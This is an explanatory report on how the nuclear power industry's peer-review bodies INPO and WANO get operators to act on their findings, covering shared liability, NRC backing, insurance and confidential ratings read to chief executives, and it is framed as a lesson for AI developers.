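# Sanctions and incentives behind nuclear industry peer review, and which of them AI developers could copy

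## What are INPO and WANO, and what can they do to a member?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit company in Atlanta, Georgia, that inspects and grades nuclear power plants in the United States. The utilities that run those plants founded it, pay for it and fill its board. INPO has no legal power over them, but they let its teams into their control rooms about every two years, send it operating data every month, and respond to its criticisms with written plans to fix the problems. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work worldwide. The utilities' reasons for cooperating determine whether other industries, including developers of advanced artificial intelligence, could copy the arrangement.

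### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College.

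The Kemeny Commission addressed its first recommendation to the nuclear industry. It wanted strict federal standards, but it said the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created INPO. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) retold this history in *Changing Business as Usual* because it wanted oil companies to set up a similar safety institute. It therefore had a reason to present INPO favorably, though it was from outside the nuclear industry.

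Much of the rest of what outsiders know about INPO comes from INPO itself, including a chapter it wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. According to that chapter, every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States has continuously been a member of INPO, which now has 22 members. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and chief executives from member utilities, and the bylaws reserve at least two seats for people with recent experience directly supervising a nuclear station. A council of 10 to 15 outsiders, including scientists, educators and business executives, has only an advisory role.

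So the inspected companies control the inspector. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, said in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026) that the chief executives on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can judge it impartially, and has at times accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

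INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) puts its budget at $81.6 million, and the budget has since grown to about $110 million. Most of it comes from dues, which rise with the number of sites and reactors a member has. Over the same period, INPO's headcount rose only from about 360 to about 375. About 305 of those are permanent employees, and most of the others are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people in 2025 for short assignments such as a single plant visit. It matches industry salaries, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect, which government agencies often cannot do.

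### One evaluation from start to finish

INPO's main tool is the evaluation, a periodic on-site review of a plant by INPO staff and visiting peers. The team compares the plant with "performance objectives and criteria" that INPO writes with the industry's help and that exceed federal requirements. They cover individual departments (operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, training) and matters common to all of them, such as whether staff learn from other plants' mishaps. INPO discourages box-ticking and does not write its reports as checklists.

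*Changing Business as Usual*, written by the oil spill commission in 2011, describes the classic form of an INPO evaluation. At the time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the 66 US nuclear sites every 24 months. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on longer loans from the industry, and a third were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. Each evaluation took five or six weeks.

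The team spent two weeks preparing, mostly by analysing data the site had sent, and then two weeks at the plant. Its members looked at how people worked as well as at the equipment, and they watched operators handle exercises in a control-room simulator. If the reactor was starting up or shutting down, they tried to watch that too. Afterwards the team took a week to review and write up its findings, and perhaps another week to go through them with INPO's president.

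INPO then presents the results to the utility's top management, including the chief executive, at an exit meeting. Besides its documented findings, the team may pass on hunches. INPO's chapter in the NRC report describes these comments as subjective and often intuitive, and they are meant to warn the utility of trouble before it shows up in the plant's performance. A regulator would find this hard, since it has to tie its complaints to a rule.

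When the team finds a large enough gap between the plant and the standard, it writes an "area for improvement", a formal record of the gap and its causes. The utility has to reply with the actions it will take, and INPO later checks whether it took them and whether they worked. INPO gives a weak plant more attention and help, often by sending someone from another utility who is good at the work the plant struggles with. Other members get the lessons through a private website, with the plant's name removed. The evaluation report itself stays confidential because INPO reasons that plant staff will speak frankly only if they trust that nobody will use their words against them in public.

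### Continuous monitoring since 2014

Because a plant can deteriorate a good deal in two years, INPO began in the second half of 2014 to monitor plants between visits. Each monitoring leader covers about six stations, reading the incoming data and talking mainly with the vice president in charge of each site. Twice a quarter, the leader sends each station's managers a summary of how INPO sees them. If the data show a decline, the leader and the station draw up a plan to stop it. INPO can hand a plant in steep decline to a separate group that specialises in recovery and spends far more time watching work on site.

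INPO rebuilt the visits around this monitoring in 2021. The large reviews now take place as WANO peer reviews, which have historically had teams of 18 to 25. INPO makes a smaller "continuum site visit" at the two-year mark between them, with a team sized to the station's record. The base team has only four people: the monitoring leader, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the exit meeting, and one peer from the industry. (INPO uses the term "areas of concern" in these visits, although Place was still using the older phrase in January 2026.) A strong plant may therefore see a full-sized team only about once in four years. INPO presents the change as a way to spare good performers and concentrate on the plants most likely to decline. The change also makes INPO rely more on data the stations report themselves when it monitors its best plants.

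Under the same reform, INPO sorts stations by how closely it engages with them, based on how well each station performs now and how likely it is to keep that up.

- **Monitoring** is for exemplary stations that find and fix their own weaknesses. Contact with INPO is routine.
- **Augmented Monitoring** is for good stations with some gaps. They need a detailed improvement plan, and INPO adds targeted help if progress is too slow.
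- **Full Monitoring** is for stations that pose a higher risk to the industry and generally cannot recover without outside help.
- **Special Focus** is a subset of Full Monitoring for particular cases, in which INPO can require recovery actions.

Place mentioned four categories in his interview with Gallier, presumably including Special Focus. He said just under 70 percent of stations were in the lightest category and gave a target of 90 percent by 2030. Those figures seem to cover the foreign stations that INPO looks after for WANO as well as the American fleet. Managers of stations in the heavier categories get more visitors and have less freedom to run their own improvement programme, so being placed in one is itself a mild sanction.

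### The rating

An evaluation also produces an overall grade, the INPO rating, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that about 40 percent of grades were 1s, another 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. With 66 sites, that last group is about seven to ten sites. INPO's president read the grades aloud to the utilities' chief executives in a closed session once a year.

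The formal scale had five grades in 2011 and still had five in INPO's account of January 2025, which lists a numerical assessment from 1 to 5 among the results of a site visit. INPO now uses the engagement categories alongside these grades. Some popular descriptions list only four grades, with 4 marking a plant in serious trouble, most likely because 4 had been the worst grade given for decades. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

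The commission also wrote that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO has no power to order one, so the plant's owner or the NRC would have to do so.

### WANO, the NRC and NEIL

WANO was founded in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl explosion. Its members run about 460 reactors in more than 30 countries. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and Place told Gallier that another was being set up in Shanghai. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, which covers all American utilities as well as operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and part of China. Because INPO runs that centre, one visit can serve as both an INPO evaluation and a WANO peer review. WANO cannot legally compel its members either, and the foreign stations under the Atlanta centre follow INPO's engagement policy voluntarily.

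The NRC is the public authority that licenses reactors, inspects them against federal rules, and publishes its assessments. It can fine an operator or order a reactor shut. In *NRC Issues Annual Assessments for Nation's Nuclear Plants*, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for performance in 2025. Its scale also has five steps, and the American Nuclear Society explains in *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* that the fifth requires a reactor to shut down while its operator deals with the problems. INPO and the NRC are separate but stay in contact. NRC staff may observe an INPO evaluation if the utility agrees, and the NRC uses some of the operating data that INPO collects. INPO's promise of confidentiality does not cover a breach of federal rules that the utility fails to report. If INPO finds a breach, it first tells the utility, and if the utility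 does not report it, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC is told.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) belongs to the utilities it insures. It covers damage to their own plants, decontamination, and the cost of outages. INPO's members have instructed it to let NEIL see their evaluation reports, and NEIL considers the ratings when it sets premiums. NEIL is the only outsider that regularly sees the ratings and has a financial reason to care about them.

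### What INPO can do to a member

INPO cannot fine a utility, grant or revoke its licence, or close its plant. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined INPO's dealings with the NRC and reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and that the industry had not meant it to replace the regulator.

INPO has a procedure for putting increasing pressure on a member that ignores it, will not or cannot fix a significant safety problem, keeps performing badly, or has its training programmes put on probation. INPO's chief executive first raises the matter with the member's chief executive and, if that fails, can take it to the member's board of directors. INPO has also dealt with cases by having a utility appear before INPO's own board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership, which INPO had never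 needed to do as of 2007.

INPO also issues rules of a kind. After a serious event or a bad trend in the industry, it can send every member a report with recommendations, and it calls compliance "mandatory" for its two highest classes of report. Evaluation teams then check whether each plant has acted and whether the action worked. But no statute requires compliance, and a utility that refused would face only the procedure just described and whatever consequences others chose to attach to INPO's disapproval.

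Most of INPO's leverage therefore has to come from the rest of the industry, the regulator, the insurer, and the utility's own board. The table lists the main sanctions and rewards that give an operator a reason to act on a finding.

| Lever | Why an operator would act on a finding |
|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident at one company's plant harms every nuclear company |
| Federal backstop | The NRC can fine an operator or order a reactor shut if self-policing fails |
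| Pressure among chief executives | Each chief executive's peers learn the plant's grade |
| Insurance | NEIL charges less for plants with better ratings |
| Executive pay | A utility can tie its managers' bonuses to the rating |
| Training accreditation | An independent board can put a plant's training programmes on probation or withdraw its approval |
| Membership | A suspended utility would lose INPO's help and could have trouble getting insurance |

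## Why does one utility care how another runs its reactors?

The accident at Three Mile Island happened at one company's plant, but within nine months every nuclear utility in the country had joined INPO. Companies usually don't mind much when a competitor gets into trouble, and they may even gain some of its customers. Most American utilities in 1979 had no competitors in their territories, so they gained nothing from another utility's trouble, but it could still harm them a great deal.

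Joseph Rees's central argument in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of INPO, is that a company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them, or lose the chance to build more, because of a careless operator elsewhere. After 1979 the industry faced a crisis of confidence that threatened its existence, and each company acquired a strong interest in how the others behaved. INPO gave them a way to act on that interest through what Rees calls "communitarian regulation", in which the members of an industry hold one another to common standards. He thinks it worked remarkably well, contrary to the usual view that companies go easy on themselves.

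People in the industry give the same explanation. INPO wrote in 2007 that utilities supported it because they recognised that the action of any one of them affects all. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said "we sink or swim together" in an article that Claims Journal ran in August 2010. These are insiders describing an arrangement they are proud of, so their explanation is worth checking against what accidents have done to companies that did not have them. An accident at one company can harm the others through public opinion, new rules, lost orders and a charge that federal law imposes on every reactor owner.

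### Public opinion, new rules and cancelled orders

Few people know which company runs which reactor, so fear of one plant easily becomes fear of all of them. In his slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), Mike Wallace, a former chief operating officer of Constellation Energy, listed the loss of public trust among the effects of the Three Mile Island accident. By his count, the industry had until then run its reactors for a combined 400 years without a major event, but that record did not protect the other companies.

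New rules affected the other utilities more directly. After the accident, the NRC set up a task force to suggest changes to basic plant safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The same account lists the main themes of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations, as classified by Rees: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience, and professionalism. None of these is specific to one reactor design or one company, so utilities with reactors from other manufacturers had to change too. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima* claims more generally that each major accident has led to stricter requirements and higher costs. An anti-nuclear campaign group hosts that paper, but few utility executives would dispute this claim.

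Wallace's figures on orders do not show how much of the decline Three Mile Island caused. He says that after the accident utilities cancelled 100 new plants and there was no new licence for 32 years. (He must mean licences for newly ordered plants, since the NRC went on licensing reactors already under construction through the 1980s.) But growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, construction costs and interest rates were rising, and utilities had begun cancelling reactors well before March 1979. The accident probably made a bad market worse.

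### What Fukushima did to other operators

An accident at one utility can shut down the reactors of others. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped, including those of companies that had played no part in the accident.

Germany is the usual example of a nuclear accident in one country harming utilities in another. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it took the oldest ones offline, and that summer parliament voted to close them all. The last three shut in April 2023. The German operators had done nothing to cause this. But Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so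 Fukushima revived a policy that many German voters wanted anyway.

Elsewhere the damage was much smaller. The preface to Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, written soon after Fukushima, says the worldwide trend towards more nuclear power had continued. France kept building reactors through the 1980s, after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. *Nuclear Energy*, Holt's 2026 briefing for Congress, mentions proposals for reactors in several countries that have never had nuclear power, some of them in the Middle East.

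An accident seems to hurt other operators most reliably within one country, where they answer to the same voters and the same regulator, so it is too strong to say that an accident anywhere hurts everyone. INPO's American members share a regulator and an electorate, but WANO's members are spread across many countries. A Chinese operator has less reason than an Ohio one to worry about a plant in Pennsylvania.

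### The bill for somebody else's accident

American reactor owners also share a liability that they can calculate to the dollar. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because people in the new industry expected that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability for an accident. The law now requires two layers of coverage for damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

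For the first layer, the owner buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. The premium is low, averaging about $1.5 million per site in 2025 according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If claims from an accident exceed $500 million, the second layer applies, and the owners of all large reactors split the excess. Each pays a "retrospective premium", which is due only after an accident. The standard policy, reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), obliges each owner to pay whether the accident was at its own reactor or at any other insured owner's.

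The maximum is currently $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any one year, according to the eCFR's *Title 10* (2026). At that rate, an owner would take more than six years to pay in full. The NRC set both amounts in 2023, raising the maximum from $131,056,000, according to its *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023). The law requires an inflation adjustment at least every five years, so another is due by 2028. If claims exhaust both layers, a surcharge of up to 5 percent can bring the total to about $165.9 million per reactor.

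The NRC counted 95 reactors in the pool in July 2025, including San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which closed long ago but whose owners would still have to pay. Together with the first layer, the pool could provide about $16.3 billion for one accident.

Constellation, for example, owns a fleet of reactors. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts for 2025, puts its share of the second layer at about $3.5 billion per accident and the most it could owe in one year at $520 million. The $3.5 billion is about 21 times the maximum for one reactor, with an allowance for plants it owns jointly. As an illustration, the first row below applies the pro rata rule to a smaller accident.

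| | Owner of one reactor | Constellation (about 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of $5.5 billion, so $5 billion to share | $53 million | $1.1 billion |
| Claims that exhaust the pool, with surcharge | $165.9 million | $3.5 billion |
| Most due in one year | $24.7 million | $520 million |

An owner cannot easily avoid paying. Each year it must show the NRC that it could raise the money, for example with a letter of credit or with accounts showing that enough cash would be available within three months. If it fails to pay after an accident, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien on everything the company owns. If the company can afford to repay the NRC but does not, the NRC can suspend and eventually end its licence. These requirements and penalties come from federal law, and INPO has no part in them.

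No American accident has reached the second layer. The insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, roughly a seventh of what the first layer would cover today. But the damage from a much worse accident could exceed the American limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media estimates of more than $90 billion for the damage from Fukushima and calculates that the limit for a similar accident, with three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid the rest, and Constellation warns its shareholders that Congress could raise the money from the nuclear industry.

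Even so, executives probably worry more about new rules or forced closures than about the retrospective premium. The Henry Fund (2026), a student investment fund at the University of Iowa, put Constellation's market value at about $107 billion in April 2026. The full $3.5 billion premium would be about 3 percent of that, spread over more than six years. If new rules or forced closures cut the company's value by a tenth, shareholders would lose about three times as much.

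The premium also doesn't reward care, because unlike NEIL's premiums, it is the same for every large reactor, whether INPO rates the plant 1 or 4. Reactors below 100 megawatts, which several start-ups hope to build, are not part of the second layer, although an accident at one of them could frighten the public just as badly. Price-Anderson therefore gives a utility a reason to care how other utilities run their reactors, but no way to make them improve.

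### Why shared fate does not make anyone careful

When an accident at one company would hurt all of them, that shared risk can weaken each company's effort to prevent one. Some of the benefit of a company's safety spending goes to the others, so a company that counts only its own costs and benefits will spend too little on safety.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 operators with one plant each. A safety programme costs an operator $30 million a year. It makes an accident less likely, which saves that operator $20 million a year in expected loss (the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability). It also saves each of the 19 others $2 million a year, or $38 million in total. The programme produces $58 million of benefit a year for $30 million, so the industry as a whole should want it, but the operator that pays for it loses $10 million a year.

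The table gives one operator's annual gain or loss, depending on what the other 19 do.

| | The 19 others run the programme | None of the others does |
|---|---|---|
| It runs the programme | +$28 million | −$10 million |
| It does not | +$38 million | $0 |

The operator is $10 million better off without the programme, whatever the others do. If all 20 reason this way, nobody runs it and each gains nothing, when each could have gained $28 million. An operator that skips the programme while the others pay is a free rider.

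A sanction of more than $10 million a year for skipping it changes the answer in both columns. The sanction could be a fine, a higher insurance premium, a lost bonus or a humiliating meeting, as long as the decision-makers dislike it enough. It also has to be likely. If the others would catch a free rider only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, which is one reason to pay for inspectors who know where to look.

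Paying those inspectors raises the same problem again. Each of the other operators gains only $2 million a year from bringing one free rider into line, so none of them would spend more than that to do it alone. They do better to share the cost. INPO's real budget averages $5 million a year per member, which would be a bargain if the gains were anything like those in the illustration.

Mergers also help a little. A company that owned seven of the 20 plants would keep $32 million of the benefit from a programme at any one of them ($20 million at that plant and $2 million at each of the other six), so it would run the programme without outside pressure. INPO now has 22 members, down from 27 in 2007, and Constellation alone would pay more than a fifth of any retrospective premium. The incentive to free-ride is probably weaker than it was in 1979, at least for the big fleets. A utility with a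 single plant is still in the position the table describes.

Other industries have the same difficulty, a type of collective action problem. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, found such problems in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme.

Rees would object that the arithmetic leaves out what is interesting about INPO. Gunningham and Rees complained in a joint article that economists study individual behaviour and neglect groups, and so overlook how effective self-regulation can be. On this view, managers who work together for years develop an "industrial morality" and come to want to run their plants well. That seems plausible, and it fits the illustration well enough. A chief executive may well spend $10 million of the company's money to avoid being known as the industry's laggard, but only if other people would find out.

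### Utilities before and after 1979

Even before Three Mile Island, an accident at one utility's reactor could harm the others, but utilities mostly behaved as though it could not. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, as Three Mile Island did. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling by mistake. The reactor was running at low power, and no disaster followed. The Kemeny Commission found that 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but the company sent no new ones. At Three Mile Island, operators made much the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open.

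Until the accident, executives thought a meltdown was nearly impossible, so the expected losses in a calculation like the one above would have looked close to zero, and a $30 million programme would have seemed a waste even for the industry as a whole. That belief could return, since the United States has gone more than 47 years without another meltdown at a commercial reactor. Nuclear News' *Constellation Q3 updates* (November 2026) reported a flurry of plans to raise the output of existing plants, along with news of the restart of Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, the undamaged neighbour of the reactor that melted.

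Wallace says that some members challenged INPO even in its first five years, when every chief executive in the industry clearly remembered the accident. The industry responded with a review by senior executives, which gave INPO more authority and led it to demand more accountability from its members.

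## How much of INPO's authority comes from the threat of federal regulation?

Fear of federal regulation did little to make some utilities obey their own industry's inspectors. They challenged INPO in its first five years, while the government was tightening the rules for all utilities and that fear should have had the most effect. This is probably because a threat to the whole industry differs from a threat to a single plant.

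If self-policing fails, every utility can expect stricter federal rules, so they all have a good reason to set up INPO and pay for it. But new rules would apply to careful and careless operators alike, so a utility that skimped on safety would suffer only part of the harm it caused. The NRC can also fine a single plant's owner or order its reactor shut. The owner bears nearly all of that cost, which gives a company that would otherwise free-ride a reason to run its plant safely.

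### INPO's weak start and the Sillin report

In its early years, INPO relied mainly on the threat of federal regulation. The NRC's *Meeting with INPO* (1982), a staff memo, describes talks about making INPO's work on radiation protection compatible with "the primary intent of rulemaking". It seems to describe a trade in which INPO's programme would take the place of a new federal rule.

INPO had much less leverage over an individual member that ignored it. The senior executives' review that Wallace credits with strengthening INPO probably led to a 1986 industry report on leadership and operational excellence, known as the Sillin report after Lelan Sillin. An early NRC transcript lists Sillin as chief executive of Northeast Utilities and a director of INPO. So the demand for a tougher INPO came at least partly from the executives whose plants it inspected.

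NRC chairman Lando Zech told utility executives that the Commission backed the challenges set out in the 1986 report and that the industry still had to meet them, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Annual Briefing on the State of the Nuclear Industry* (1988). He complained that some plants obeyed the rules but contributed nothing to the industry's improvement.

In return, the industry hoped for freedom to devise its own solutions. At the same meeting, Robert Campbell, the chairman of Pennsylvania Power and Light, praised the NRC for letting utilities do this on operator testing and training and then judging the results, and he asked it to do the same for maintenance. The NRC issued a federal maintenance rule in 1991 anyway, although it later endorsed the industry's guidance on how to comply. The threat of new rules was evidently real, and utilities could not always prevent them through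 good behaviour.

### What the NRC learns from INPO

A utility that ignores an INPO finding has more to fear if the NRC is likely to hear about the problem. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO lets NRC managers read evaluation reports at INPO's offices and lets inspectors read a plant's reports on site. (The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2013) later replaced it, so some details may have changed.)

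The General Accounting Office found in 1991 that the NRC's resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, had to read INPO's reports. The inspectors compared the reports with the NRC's own results and checked that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety issue INPO had found. They were not allowed to keep copies or base regulatory action on the reports.

INPO and the NRC also talk directly. *Changing Business as Usual* reported in 2011 that they met formally four times a year and that INPO notified the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. INPO's chapter in the 2026 NRC report mentions annual meetings between their leaders. Under the 2007 agreement, their staff also hold conference calls about recent events.

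INPO keeps its ratings confidential, and it also limits how the NRC can use other information. The NRC treats most of the plant-level performance data it gets from INPO as confidential, and has agreed to check the figures with the plant before using them in decisions about it. In an undated letter to the NRC, INPO objected to the NRC's use of performance indicators to compare plants and pressure utilities. The utilities had developed the indicators to track their own progress.

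The 2007 agreement commits the NRC to only limited support for INPO. The NRC will pursue correction of an INPO finding only if it concerns a significant safety problem and the NRC has no other reasonable way to meet its legal duties. But the agreement isn't legally binding, and an inspector who has read about a badly maintained pump can still inspect the pump. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors already knew about any significant problems. If they were right, a utility that neglected such a problem had more to fear from the NRC's own inspections than from anything INPO might pass on.

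### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and punish a company only if it fails to cooperate. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent revocation. Most cases should end at the base, because the company knows what will follow if it refuses.

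Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation and rises to detailed government rules with mandatory punishments. It corresponds to the threat of tighter rules for every utility, while the pyramid of sanctions corresponds to the threat against one plant. INPO and the NRC together provide something close to the pyramid of sanctions:

| Step | Who takes it |
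|---|---|
| Record a finding and ask for a written reply | INPO |
| Go to the chief executive, then the utility's board | INPO |
| Suspend the utility's membership | INPO |
| Issue a notice of violation or a fine | NRC |
| Order the reactor shut | NRC |
| Revoke the licence | NRC |

INPO's standards exceed federal requirements, so a plant can fall well short of them without breaking any rule, as Zech noticed in 1988. The NRC can do little about such a plant. The NRC's backing therefore matters most when a plant is in serious trouble, and it does little to explain why a utility with an INPO rating of 2 would work hard for a 1.

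World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that during INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had resolved particular safety issues. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this from companies that knew the NRC could order the same thing. The companies may also have worried about what INPO had found. INPO has never operated without the NRC, so nobody can say how many would have listened to INPO if there had been no regulator.

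The pyramid also depends on a regulator that is willing to use the upper steps. The NRC did so in 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant shut after INPO had complained about it for more than two years. One such order may be enough to make other utilities take the threat seriously for a long time. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do the job. That seems too sweeping, given the Peach Bottom order.

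### Investment banks without a backstop

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, tried supervising investment banks without stronger regulation to fall back on. Congress had given no agency full authority over the big investment banks' parent companies, so in 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme to fill the gap. *Changing Business as Usual* says that the SEC delegated risk assessment to the banks themselves. Bear Stearns and others failed to assess what a sharp fall in house prices would do to their mortgage investments. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". By then JPMorgan Chase had bought Bear Stearns in a rescue, and Lehman Brothers, another participant, was bankrupt.

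This is what the pyramid would predict. The SEC had legal power over the banks' brokerage subsidiaries, but it could not make the parent companies join the programme or stay in it. If a parent took too much risk, the SEC could do little more than try to persuade it to stop.

But the SEC's experience supports the case for a backstop only weakly. Besides lacking a backstop, the programme did not have the banks inspect one another, and it had nothing like an INPO evaluation team. Washington Mutual, a savings bank, also failed in the same month, even though it was under compulsory supervision by a federal regulator with full legal powers.

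The oil spill commission's other example involves the electric utilities themselves. After political opposition blocked regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back and the utilities followed a voluntary plan drawn up by their trade group. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants and was a member of INPO. Both INPO and the NRC inspected its nuclear plants, while its coal ash was covered only by a voluntary plan with no regulator behind it. One accident does not prove much, but the kind of company involved can't explain this difference in oversight.

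### The NRC's inspection cuts

The NRC, which INPO relies on for its strongest threat, now uses INPO to justify doing less oversight itself. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House has directed the NRC to make changes that include cutting oversight resources and putting more effort into licensing. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended many of these plans, including fewer inspections, by saying that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. He called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

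The NRC has previously reduced some of its own oversight because of INPO's work. GAO found that in 1982 the NRC cut back a type of special inspection, in which teams of 6 to 10 people examined how a plant was managed, because INPO was doing similar evaluations. The NRC had also dropped about 12 public notices of safety problems over two years because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. GAO wanted the NRC to publish such notices anyway, and under the 2007 agreement an INPO warning cannot be the only reason for not issuing one. But GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at the time.

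The 2026 changes affect the baseline programme, the routine inspections that every plant receives. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) lists several changes that the Commission had directed or approved, and gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date for the new and updated procedures.

| Inspection | Change |
|---|---|
| How the plant finds and fixes problems | Every three years instead of two, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope |
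| Engineering | A team inspection every three years |
| Security | A revised programme |
| Other routine inspections | Some procedures merged and others dropped |

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, went further and proposed eliminating two of the performance indicators that the NRC uses to judge plants. One counts emergency shutdowns with complications, and the other tracks whether backup safety systems are available and reliable. By May the NRC had only acknowledged receiving the proposals.

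There is a reasonable case for the cuts. Plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in the 1980s, and nearly all of them are in the NRC's top category. The NRC says the new programme draws on extensive suggestions from its own inspectors and removes redundant checks. If INPO already examines a subject more thoroughly than the NRC does, an NRC inspection may take up the plant's time without finding anything new. The NRC can also send extra inspectors to plants that perform badly.

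But fewer inspections give the NRC fewer chances to catch a utility that has ignored INPO. In the earlier illustration, the penalty for skipping a safety programme had to exceed $20 million if the chance of being caught was one in two. The penalty would have to exceed $30 million if the chance fell to one in three. The inspection of how plants fix their problems matters most here, because it checks whether managers act on what they know. The NRC has kept the part that examines a plant's system for correcting faults, which limits the loss of oversight, but it will carry out that examination less often.

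The NRC and INPO are also relaxing their checks on the same plants. INPO cut back its visits to strong performers in 2021. If a good plant began to decline, both might notice later than before. James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, wrote in slides for a talk at Stanford that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient", though he may have meant only that it needs constant vigilance.

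These changes don't affect the NRC's legal power to close a reactor, so they probably weaken the threat to a single plant only a little. That threat would weaken much more if utilities came to believe that the NRC would not use this power because of political pressure to cut oversight. The threat of stricter rules for everyone already looks weaker, at least until another accident.

New companies may be the first to respond to the change. In April 2026, nine companies were taking part in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, and Camacho found that only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing more about how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors.

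## How do confidential ratings put pressure on chief executives?

When a plant obeys the law but falls short of INPO's standards, INPO can tell the chief executives of all the other nuclear utilities, but it tells almost nobody else. Much of its influence comes from being able to inform those executives.

### The closed session

INPO holds a conference for chief executives every year. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes a private session there for only the chief executives of the 26 utilities that then ran reactors. INPO's president told them the grade of every site in the country, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

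Executives had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, Claims Journal reported in 2010. Jim von Suskil, NRG Energy's vice president for nuclear oversight, said in the same article that the other executives challenged anyone with a poor plant, asking about his decisions, what he had done about the problem, what results he had seen and how the plant would improve.

At the conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the sites with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer (the executive in charge of a utility's reactors) compared a 1 to an Academy Award. Everyone at the conference attended the dinner, so the other guests could work out that a site INPO had not named had a 2 or worse, but not which sites had a 4.

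The table applies the commission's percentages to the 66 sites of the time.

| Grade | Share of grades | Sites | What happened at the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | About 26 | Congratulated at the dinner |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | 26 to 33 | Read out in the closed session only |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | 7 to 10 | Read out in the closed session, with an explanation for a 4 |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | 0 | |

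These proportions help explain why a utility with a 2 would work for a 1, which fear of the NRC does not explain. If only one or two plants a year could win the honour, most executives would ignore it. With about 26 winners, a 1 was within reach of most utilities, and an executive whose plants went unmentioned had to listen to a long list of other utilities' plants.

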